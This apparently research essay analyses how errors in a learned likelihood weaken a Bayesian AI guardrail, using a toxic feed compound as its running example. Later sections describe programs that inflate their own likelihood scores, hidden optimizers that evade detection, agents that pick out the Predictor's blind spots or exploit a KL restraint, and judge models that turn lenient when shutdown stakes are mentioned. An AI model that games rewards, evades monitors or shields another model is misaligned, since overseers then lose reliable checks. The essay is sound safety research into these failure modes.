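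Wrongly setting a likelihood to zero is the worst error, because no later evidence can undo it. If a model assigned zero probability to a toxic compound getting a clean report, one clean report would rule out toxicity for good, however many animals later died. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) avoids this by building an error rate into the likelihood. It starts by assuming that one example in 100 has the wrong label, so a mismatch makes a theory less likely without ruling it out. This precaution is sensible, but it would not correct a likelihood of 0.3 that should be 0.6.

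The order of the questions also affected the answers. Claude gave a final probability of 100 per cent in all 210 trials when Vitali and Banaji asked for the likelihoods first, but its median answer was 95 per cent when they asked for them last. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a study of how framing and the method of asking affect probability updates, cites a related finding by Kamath and colleagues that reasoning models rarely give mid-range probabilities and lean towards the extremes. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), stronger evidence often raised the models' stated confidence, as it should, but GPT-4o's token probabilities did not properly reflect how specific the evidence was or how credible its source.

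Consistency also depends on whether a model has access to its earlier answers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for probabilities of related future events. They tested three rules: the probabilities of exhaustive alternatives should add up to one, a broader event should be at least as probable as a narrower one, and different wordings of the same event should get the same probability. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the questions together, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in 10 per cent of the scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one out of 30.

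The result for separate conversations is more relevant here because the Predictor keeps no memory between queries. If it were asked for the probability of a clean report under "safe" in one call and under "toxic" in another, it would have no way to make the two answers consistent. Developers could reduce the problem by asking about all the competing theories in one call.

Filbry and colleagues also tested how well models update. They invented families of proteins, gave the models the probability of each laboratory result for each family, and asked which family an unknown protein belonged to. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' final probability on the right family was at least 30 percentage points below an ideal Bayesian's. With reasoning, the newer models' answers were almost exact. In a harder version with no simple formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the output of simulations it had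 not run, but it matched the ideal Bayesian once it could run code.

So language models can already do the arithmetic of Bayes' rule very well, but in that test the researchers supplied the likelihoods. In a second test, based on 20 Questions, the models supplied their own likelihoods, and the researchers checked only whether the updates were consistent with them. A model that starts with a clean-report probability of 0.3 and updates flawlessly will arrive at 0.004 for the compound, with no sign that anything is wrong.

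### Copies that look like new evidence

A likelihood can be correct for each report but wrong for all of them together. Suppose the five clean reports on the compound are copies of one study. They then provide only as much evidence as one report, and the probability of toxicity is 0.40. A system that treats them as independent puts it at 0.12, even with the correct figure of 0.6. With the learned figure, the same mistake lowers the probability from 0.25 to 0.004.

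Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, measured how current models handle this. In their puzzles, two sources each issue three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and each report is right 65 per cent of the time. The researchers varied how closely the errors in one source's reports were related, from independent to identical, and told the models the exact degree. They then estimated how many independent reports would carry the same weight with a model as three agreeing reports from one source.

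| Dependence between one source's reports | Correct weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | close to exact | 2.91 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was as accurate as Opus. Haiku counted three copies almost as three separate reports, while GPT-6 Luna, another small model, gave the evidence too little weight.

A common fix is to tell the model to count each source only once. This helped Haiku when the reports were copies, but did about as much harm when they were independent. Opus and Sol also did worse on independent reports, because they followed the instruction and threw away good evidence. A blanket rule is therefore a poor substitute for knowing how the reports are related.

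Opus and Sol did so well partly because the prompt stated how the reports were related. Real reports rarely come with this information. Contextualization should help because it records who said what and when, which can reveal that five articles quote one study, but it will not reveal that five separate laboratories bought the same faulty test kit unless somebody wrote that down.

### Remedies and errors that models share

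The safety margin that Bengio and colleagues recommend allows for error in the network but not in the likelihood. Even if the margin lowered the guardrail's limit from 0.01 to 0.006, the compound would still pass, because its learned estimate is 0.004.

A margin for likelihood error would have to grow with the evidence, and it works only if the developers already have a good idea of how wrong the likelihood is. If they knew that the trained model could understate the odds of toxicity by a factor of two per report, they could double the final odds once for each report. The guardrail would then approve the compound after 12 clean reports, exactly as it would with the correct likelihood. But if they allowed for a factor of three, no number of clean reports would be enough, because each clean report cuts the learned odds to a third and the margin would triple them again.

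Checking for harm under several theories, as in the 2024 bounds on a Bayesian guardrail, has a similar weakness. A guardrail that considers every theory with a posterior of at least 0.05 would include "toxic" at 0.12 and block the compound, but would exclude it at 0.004. A lower cutoff would keep the theory included for longer, but after ten clean reports the cutoff would have to be below 0.00002.

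The guarantee behind those bounds also fails. It relies on the fact that, if the compound is toxic, the odds of "safe" do not rise on average as reports come in. With the correct likelihood, a clean report multiplies these odds by 1.5 and an adverse one by 0.25, and the average is exactly one:

0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 1

With the learned likelihood, the factors are 3 and 1/7, and the odds of the false theory rise by 86 per cent per report on average:

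0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1/7 = 1.86

One could also use several likelihood models and act on the most worrying answer. This works well if at least one of the models is roughly right.

| Model's probability of a clean report if toxic | Probability of toxicity after five clean reports | Decision at a threshold of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.002 | Allow |
| 0.30 | 0.004 | Allow |
| 0.35 | 0.009 | Allow |
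| 0.60 | 0.12 | Block |

Even if the system starts out unsure whether the right figure is 0.3 or 0.6, gives them equal weight, and averages over them, it puts the probability of toxicity at 0.06 and blocks the compound.

Without the last model in the table, however, every model approves. Their estimates differ by a factor of five, but they are all wrong in the same direction. This could easily happen. For example, if published papers rarely mention toxic compounds that passed their early tests, every model trained on those papers would tend to underestimate how often toxic compounds pass. Adding more models trained on the same papers would do little to make wrong approvals rarer.

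Showing the models each other's answers may not help. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model adopts a wrong answer from an outside source more often when it already finds that answer plausible. A second model with the same biases would supply answers of that kind, and its agreement would look like confirmation.

Abstention fails in the same way if the system abstains only when its posterior is uncertain or its models disagree. In the compound example, the learned posterior is confident and the models agree, so the system would not abstain. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed training a Scientist AI to learn how much to trust its own outputs. This would help if the training compared the outputs with real results, but a measure of trust derived from the same likelihood would have the same fault. A fixed rule is cruder but more robust. For example, the scaffold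 could require a toxicologist to review every new compound with fewer than 12 independent reports. That would delay many safe compounds, but it would work even if every model shared the error, because it does not use their estimates.

The most direct remedy is to check the likelihood against cases with known answers. Suppose researchers take 50 compounds that later proved toxic and look up one early report on each. They would expect about 15 clean reports under the learned likelihood and about 30 under the true one, so even this small sample would expose the error. Testing the guardrail's final decisions would take far longer, because wrongly approved disasters are much rarer than clean reports on toxic compounds. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) builds a similar check into its method. It has a language model make predictions under each theory and calculates the likelihood by comparing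 them with the true answers, instead of asking the model how probable the data are.

This requires known cases that resemble the new one, and there may be none for an AI agent's unprecedented plan. Even for compounds, the known cases can be misleading. People are most likely to go on believing a toxic compound is safe when all its reports are clean, so such a compound will be missing from the list of 50. The researchers would then find too few clean reports among toxic compounds, and their corrected likelihood would still be too low.

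## Whether likelihood error can bring in goals

With the wrong likelihood, the guardrail approves a toxic feed compound because it calculates the probability of toxicity as 0.004 instead of 0.12. A guardrail with the goal of getting the compound on the market would also approve it. The accuracy claim is false in both cases, but the difference matters because a system with a goal would keep making errors that further that goal, while errors caused by a wrong likelihood need not further any goal.

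The simplest argument that error can't bring in goals is that a likelihood is a table of numbers. Changing an entry from 0.6 to 0.3 changes what the evidence implies, but nothing in the table ranks one future above another, and no step in Bayes' rule could add a ranking. Bengio and colleagues argue along these lines in the 2026 paper, accepting that approximation error calls for caution but saying that it does not by itself create a reward for steering the world. But they have in mind a network that falls short of the right target. A learned likelihood changes the target, so it needs a separate argument.

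### Judging by answers or by training

A mistaken likelihood can produce the same probability as a preference. Suppose the developers of the well Predictor mistakenly set the test strips' false-alarm rate at 10 per cent instead of 20. After one red strip, the Predictor then gives the probability of contamination as one in two instead of one in three. A classifier trained with double weight on contaminated wells gives the same answer, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that such a classifier has a preference.

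After a second red strip, the two give different probabilities. The correct probability is 0.69, but the double-weighted classifier gives 0.82 and the Predictor with the wrong false-alarm rate gives 0.90. The Predictor applies the wrong rate to every strip, so the effect grows with the evidence, while the classifier's double weight counts only once.

Consequence-invariance can be tested in a Predictor's answers or in its training, and the two tests treat error differently. A Predictor passes the first, behavioural test if it gives the same probability to a question and its shuffled counterpart. Bengio and colleagues accept that lopsided errors make a Predictor fail this test. Suppose a language model has read far more about the eastern site for the village well than about the western one, and gives the eastern site a 60 per cent chance of winning a fair coin toss. A Predictor trained on that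 figure fails the behavioural test. In the 2026 design, lopsided errors should fade as training brings the network closer to the ideal posterior, but in this example the error would remain even after perfect training, because it is part of the training target.

However, the behavioural test doesn't detect the error about the compound, which could poison the animals, even though it does detect a harmless bias about a coin toss. A shuffle doesn't change the past, and the past includes anything that could have caused a record in the dataset. If the five clean reports are in the dataset, the compound's toxicity belongs to the past, so no shuffle changes it and the test places no limit on its probability.

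Under Requirement 3.36, the informal training test, nothing in training may reward a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Training towards a fixed but mistaken likelihood gives no such reward, so a plain error passes. The formal version, Requirement 5.4, is stricter because the objective must give a Predictor and its shuffled version the same error score. An objective built on the 60 per cent figure gives a score of zero to a Predictor that reports 0.6 for the eastern site, but a positive score to its shuffled version, which reports 0.4. The objective therefore fails. An error only in the network would not cause this failure.

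Kenton and colleagues' informal test is the better guide to whether there is a goal. If the 60 per cent figure comes only from the amount of text about each site, training would have produced the same figure even if the answers had different effects, so by this test it reflects no goal.

### Neutral relative to a wrong prior

The developers could reply that 60 per cent is simply their prior. This reply works mathematically. Write L for the learned likelihood, and multiply it by the original prior over theories:

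P̂₀(theory, data, future) = P₀(theory) × L(data, future | theory)

If L is a proper probability distribution for each theory, then P̂₀ is also a proper probability distribution, and conditioning it on the dataset gives the learned-likelihood posterior. Proposition 5.3 holds even for a slanted prior, so this posterior is consequence-invariant relative to P̂₀.

This is a weak kind of neutrality, since a likelihood that made one company's failures look almost impossible would satisfy it too. Bengio and colleagues ask that the prior and the dataset be used only as sources of knowledge, not to bring about a particular outcome. A learned likelihood is a third input and should meet the same condition. It is also harder to inspect, because a language model's likelihoods depend on billions of weights. Developers can write a prior that favours short theories in a few lines.

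The reply also assumes that P̂₀ exists. For each theory, the probabilities of all possible reports have to add up to one. Suppose a language model assigns a probability of 0.3 to a toxic compound getting a clean report and, in a separate conversation, 0.9 to it getting an adverse report. No probability distribution can include both values, because they add up to 1.2. The order of the evidence can cause the same problem, because the joint probability of two reports has to be the same whichever one the model evaluates first.

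A language model's probabilities for whole texts add up to one, but the percentages it states for events often don't, as Filbry and colleagues found when they asked related questions in separate conversations. If only two reports are possible and the model gives them 0.3 and 0.9, developers can divide both figures by 1.2 to get 0.25 and 0.75. They can't do this for an event with countless possible descriptions. If the scores fit no joint distribution, the result isn't neutral relative to any prior, and Proposition 5.3 doesn't apply.

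### Goals in the training text and in the ratings

Likelihoods learned from human text may contain errors that reflect the writers' goals, unlike a plain error, which has no goal behind it. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a predictor trained on raw text learns the patterns writers use to pursue their goals. For example, feed companies have a reason to write that safety tests catch nearly every toxic compound. A model that learned from their brochures would underestimate the probability that a toxic compound gets a clean report, as in the compound example.

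The error then serves the companies' goal, although neither the model nor the Predictor has that goal. If confidence in safety tests didn't help to sell feed, the brochures would be different, and so would the likelihood. Contextualization is meant to prevent this by recording a brochure as something a company said. But it applies only to the Predictor's own dataset, so it doesn't correct a likelihood from an existing language model that learned from raw text.

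Tuning a model on people's approval adds a second source of slant. Developers commonly reward answers that raters like and add a penalty for moving too far from the original model's probabilities. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best policy under this objective has the form of a Bayesian update:

tuned probability ∝ original probability × exp(r)

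Here r is the rating scaled by the strength of the penalty. The original model acts as the prior, and approval replaces evidence.

Suppose the original model correctly gives a toxic compound a 0.6 probability of a clean report and a 0.4 probability of an adverse one. Raters prefer to hear that the test would find a problem, and they rate that answer 1.25 higher. The odds of an adverse report rise by a factor of e^1.25, or about 3.5, and the probability of a clean report falls to 0.3. This is the same wrong figure as before, and one cannot tell from the number alone that it came from raters' preferences.

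Such a bias looks like a goal because training selected the answers for their effect on people. Requirement 3.36 doesn't clearly forbid the bias, since the requirement concerns the effects of the Predictor's own answers, and the raters judged a different model. Developers who use a learned likelihood should apply the requirement to every model that supplies part of the training target.

It would be worse if the likelihoods came from a model with goals. Fornasiere and colleagues say that instruction tuning or reinforcement learning can easily make a language model goal-directed. If such a model knew that a guardrail would learn from its likelihoods, it could skew them so that the guardrail would allow its own plans. The Predictor would still have no goal, but it would be learning from likelihoods chosen to serve another model's goals.

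### Theories that inflate their own scores

A flawed scoring system can also favour bad theories without anyone intending it. In the 2026 design, a theory is a program, and in some statistical modelling languages the program calculates its own likelihood. It can then raise its score without explaining the data any better. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, studied how quickly a language model learns to write such programs.

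They used reinforcement learning to train a four-billion-parameter model to write programs that explain three yes-or-no observations. The reward was the log-likelihood that each program reported. There are eight possible sequences of observations, and a proper program gives them probabilities that add up to one, so its log-likelihood cannot be above zero.

The researchers ran the training twice, and at the fifth step of each run they found one improper program among the eight they checked. Over the two runs, 17 programs reached the reward limit of +20. Some of the programs counted the same observation twice, and others added a bonus to the score, sometimes under an innocent label such as "regularisation". Programs with added score terms made up 4.6 per cent of the valid programs in one run and 3.6 per cent in the other. Untrained models produced exploits of any kind less than 1 per cent of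 the time.

A program that gives each of the eight sequences a probability of 1/8 has a log-likelihood of −2.08. If it adds a bonus of 10, it reports 7.92 but explains the observations no better than before, and its eight "probabilities" now add up to about 22,000.

Unlike the reinforcement learning used in the experiment, the sampler in the 2025 proposal doesn't search for the highest score, but it would still be vulnerable. Suppose theories with this bonus together have one thousandth of the prior probability and otherwise fit the data as well as the rest. The bonus multiplies their weight by 22,000, so a perfect sampler would draw one of them 96 per cent of the time.

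This is a bias rather than a goal about the world. Training rewards the program's author for a high score, and a bonus raises the score regardless of what the theory implies about feed or wells. Inflated theories could therefore make a compound look either safer or more dangerous than it is. They would serve a goal if an agent wrote the theories and gave the bonus only to those that made its plan look safe. The 2026 design guards against this by letting the Explainer propose hidden facts while only the Predictor assigns their probabilities.

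Karwowski and colleagues also provide a remedy, a restricted language in which a program must use each observation exactly once and can't add bonuses. They prove that every program in this language is proper. A simpler checker for a widely used modelling language rejected all 20 exploits they tried it on. The restrictions seem practical, since 62 per cent of 1,163 existing models from the web satisfied a similar set of rules with at most minor changes. But the remedy wouldn't detect the error in the compound example, because the probabilities that the learned likelihood gives for a toxic compound, 0.3 for a clean report and 0.7 for an adverse one, add up to one.

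### Choosing a likelihood by its results

Developers who suspect that a likelihood is wrong will want to compare it with what happens after deployment. That comparison can bring in a real goal, even if nobody changes the network's training objective.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrates the problem with a simple task. A learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. Guessing zero for both minimizes the expected error in each round. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected error now but removes the first number's variance from the next round, so it lowers the total error over time if that variance is large enough.

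Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent kept making the honest guesses, because each update reduced only the current error. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The loss was unchanged, but the learners now often guessed high, which made their own future easier to predict. In a simulated news service, recommenders trained this way changed users' interests sooner, faster and further. As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from its own influence. This worked for the simple task but not for the news service.

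The same thing could happen with the feed compound. Suppose it is toxic, and developers try two likelihoods on different farms. Farmers who hear that the probability of toxicity is 0.12 keep testing their animals and find the illness. Farmers who hear 0.004 stop testing, so they record nothing. If the developers treat recorded illness as the outcome, the squared error is 0.77 for the forecast of 0.12 and 0.000016 for the forecast of 0.004. The developers would keep the wrong likelihood because its forecast led farmers to stop testing.

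If a low forecast had made farmers test more, the developers would have made the opposite choice. The selection process therefore adapts to the effects of the answers, so Kenton and colleagues' test would count it as an agent. The only fault in the chosen network, however, may be a wrong number.

Bengio and colleagues' ban on selecting by consequences rules this out. A test on 50 compounds with known histories is acceptable because the Predictor's forecasts could not have changed what happened to them. If developers add the farms' results to a later dataset, they should record that a farm reported no illness, and preferably also that it had stopped testing. The Predictor could then infer that the lack of reported illness is weak evidence, provided that the likelihood it assigns to that lack of reports is right.

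### A hidden optimizer with the same errors

An inner optimizer in the network's weights would have a goal in the fullest sense. Bengio and colleagues take the idea of an inner optimizer from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. A wrong likelihood can make an inner optimizer harder to detect, but it doesn't create one.

Bengio and colleagues rely partly on training to penalise the errors that such an optimizer would need to make. With a learned likelihood, that penalty disappears wherever the answer that serves the optimizer's goal matches the mistaken target. Suppose the goal is to get the compound on the market, so the optimizer reports 0.004. Its error is zero because the mistaken target is also 0.004. A network that reported the correct 0.12 would have a squared error of 0.013, and training would push it towards 0.004.

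The Explainer's account would not help either, because an honest account of the mistaken calculation would be the same as a scheming network's: toxic compounds usually fail their tests, and this one passed five.

If the likelihood's errors were unrelated to the optimizer's goal, they would rarely protect the optimizer for long, because a plan that required thousands of wrong answers would run into many questions on which the likelihood was right. But errors that come from persuasive writing tend to be biased in the same direction. They would give more protection to an optimizer whose aims resembled the writers' aims, especially if it had picked up its aims from the same text. This is a guess that would need an experiment to test.

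### An agent that searches for mistakes

The goal can also belong to an agent outside the system, who looks for questions the Predictor gets wrong. Suppose the agent has 1,000 versions of a harmful plan, each with a true risk of 12 per cent. The Predictor's errors in the log-odds of harm are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, so they favour nobody. But if the agent submits the version the Predictor rates safest, the estimated log-odds will on average be about 3.2 too low, which makes the estimated odds of harm about 25 times too small. The Predictor then puts the risk at about 0.5 per cent, and a guardrail with a 1 per cent threshold lets the plan through.

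The pattern in the approved plans comes entirely from the agent's choice of what to submit. Someone who read only the list of approved plans might still conclude that the Predictor was helping the agent.

An agent can do something similar without any mistake in the likelihood, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show. They consider a common way to restrain a reinforcement learning agent, which is to penalise it for departing from the behaviour of a trusted model. The penalty is large if the agent does things that the model considers very unlikely. In their analysis, the trusted model is a Bayesian predictor of what careful people would do. Even an ideal predictor of this kind is a poor restraint, for the following reasons:

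- For every theory of how people behave, there is another that agrees with it until some new kind of event occurs and then switches to whatever earns the agent the most reward.
- If the switch takes 30 extra bits to describe, the second theory starts with about a billionth of the first one's probability.
- Until the event occurs, both theories predict the same behaviour, so the data never lower that ratio.
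- Once the event has occurred, the agent can follow the second theory for the rest of its life at a total cost of at most 30 bits.

More data helps very little because, although it makes simple unprecedented events rarer, the complexity of the simplest one yet to occur grows extremely slowly.

In an experiment from the same paper, Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text, played a student, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. The agent's reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. Over a whole conversation, the agent could depart from what Mixtral would have written as the teacher by at most 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 20 nats, the agents learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either. Each empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5, and the short turns left room for more replies.

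The agents used most of the nats they were allowed on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent used almost no more. Agents limited to 10 nats did the same less reliably. A 10-nat limit is supposed to rule out behaviour much rarer than one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the original model's teaching above that of the 20-nat agents 89 per cent of the time.

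Mixtral had no goal of silence, but the agent exploited the small probability that a predictor has to give to behaviour it can't rule out. A more accurate likelihood would therefore not remove the problem, although a less accurate one would give the agent more to exploit.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic restraint. It assigns each action the lowest probability that any plausible theory gives it, and assigns the remaining probability to asking a person for help. They prove that this is very likely to restrain the agent at least as tightly as the real people's behaviour would. But nobody yet knows how to compute it for a large model. The proof also holds only if the true theory stays on the list of plausible ones, and a wrong likelihood can remove it, as happened to "toxic" in the compound example.

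### Swapping who benefits

A test using the compound example could help to distinguish errors from goals. After the five laboratories have reported, a fair coin toss gives one of two companies, Alder or Birch, the sole licence to sell the compound. The other company sells a rival product and would gain from a ban on the compound. The researchers ask the Predictor for the probability that the compound is toxic, once with Alder holding the licence and once with Birch. They then add an adverse report and ask both questions again.

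| Predictor | Five clean reports, Alder licensed | Five clean reports, Birch licensed | Adverse report added, Alder licensed | Adverse report added, Birch licensed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct likelihood | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Learned likelihood | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Favours Alder | 0.004 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

The mistaken Predictor's answers change with the evidence but not with the licence, while the answers of the Predictor that favours Alder change with both. When Alder is licensed, the second and third Predictors give the same answers, so a test without the swap couldn't distinguish them.

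The coin toss has to come after the reports, because a company that paid for the tests might have influenced them, and the Predictor would be right to account for that. The question has to be about toxicity rather than harm, because a ban can change the harm but not the toxicity. The researchers also need to try many pairs of company names. If the answer depends on the name Alder even when neither company has anything to gain, the likely cause is something in the training text about companies called Alder.

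A second swap would test whether the Predictor has a preference about the decision. The researchers would tell it in one query that a low answer will lead to approval, and in another that a low answer will lead to a ban. A Predictor that wanted the compound sold would give a low answer to the first query and a high answer to the second, while one that was only mistaken would answer 0.004 both times.

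The closest published experiment does half of this. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to judge whether 1,520 fixed responses were safe. In some runs, they added a sentence telling the judge either that low scores would lead to the retraining or permanent shutdown of the model that wrote the responses, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. The judges mostly became more lenient. In the largest shift, one judge's rate of "unsafe" verdicts on subtly harmful responses fell from 33.1 to 23.3 per cent. That judge wrote out its reasoning, and a keyword search of 4,560 of these texts found no mention of the consequences, so a swap is still needed even when a model's reasoning can be read.

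These results could mean that the judges were protecting the other model, but leniency helped that model in all three conditions. A further test could make a "safe" verdict lead to shutdown. If the judges then became stricter, their verdicts would depend on what happens to the model, but if they stayed lenient, the extra sentence itself would be the more likely cause. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Judge models found fewer violations of a rule when they saw it among many others than when they saw it alone, even though the stakes were the same.

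Even a full swap would miss most of the ways in which a learned likelihood can let a goal in.

| Source of the slant | Whose goal it serves | Would either swap change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' brochures | The companies' | No, if all companies write the same way |
| Tuning on approval | The raters' | No, unless they favoured one company or decision |
| Inflated scores | Nobody's | No |
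| Selection by recorded illness | The selection process's | No, if it only left a wrong number behind |
| Hidden optimizer | The network's | Yes, if its goal depends on the licence or the decision |
| Outside agent | The agent's | No, for any single question |

A Predictor can therefore pass and still give answers that serve somebody's goal. It can also pass and be badly wrong, as the Predictor with the learned likelihood is here.

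A hidden optimizer could also go undetected if it optimized for something the researchers didn't think to swap, or if it acted only rarely. If it slanted one answer in 1,000, the researchers would need about 3,000 pairs of questions for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one slanted answer. They would also have to distinguish that answer from ordinary noise.

An optimizer might also recognise an invented licence and behave well until it met a real one. To make this harder, the scaffold could take real questions from users and send the Predictor a swapped copy of each. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so it couldn't compare the two versions. But if the real licence were public knowledge, the swapped copy would contradict the Predictor's records, and a capable optimizer could still tell which question was the test.
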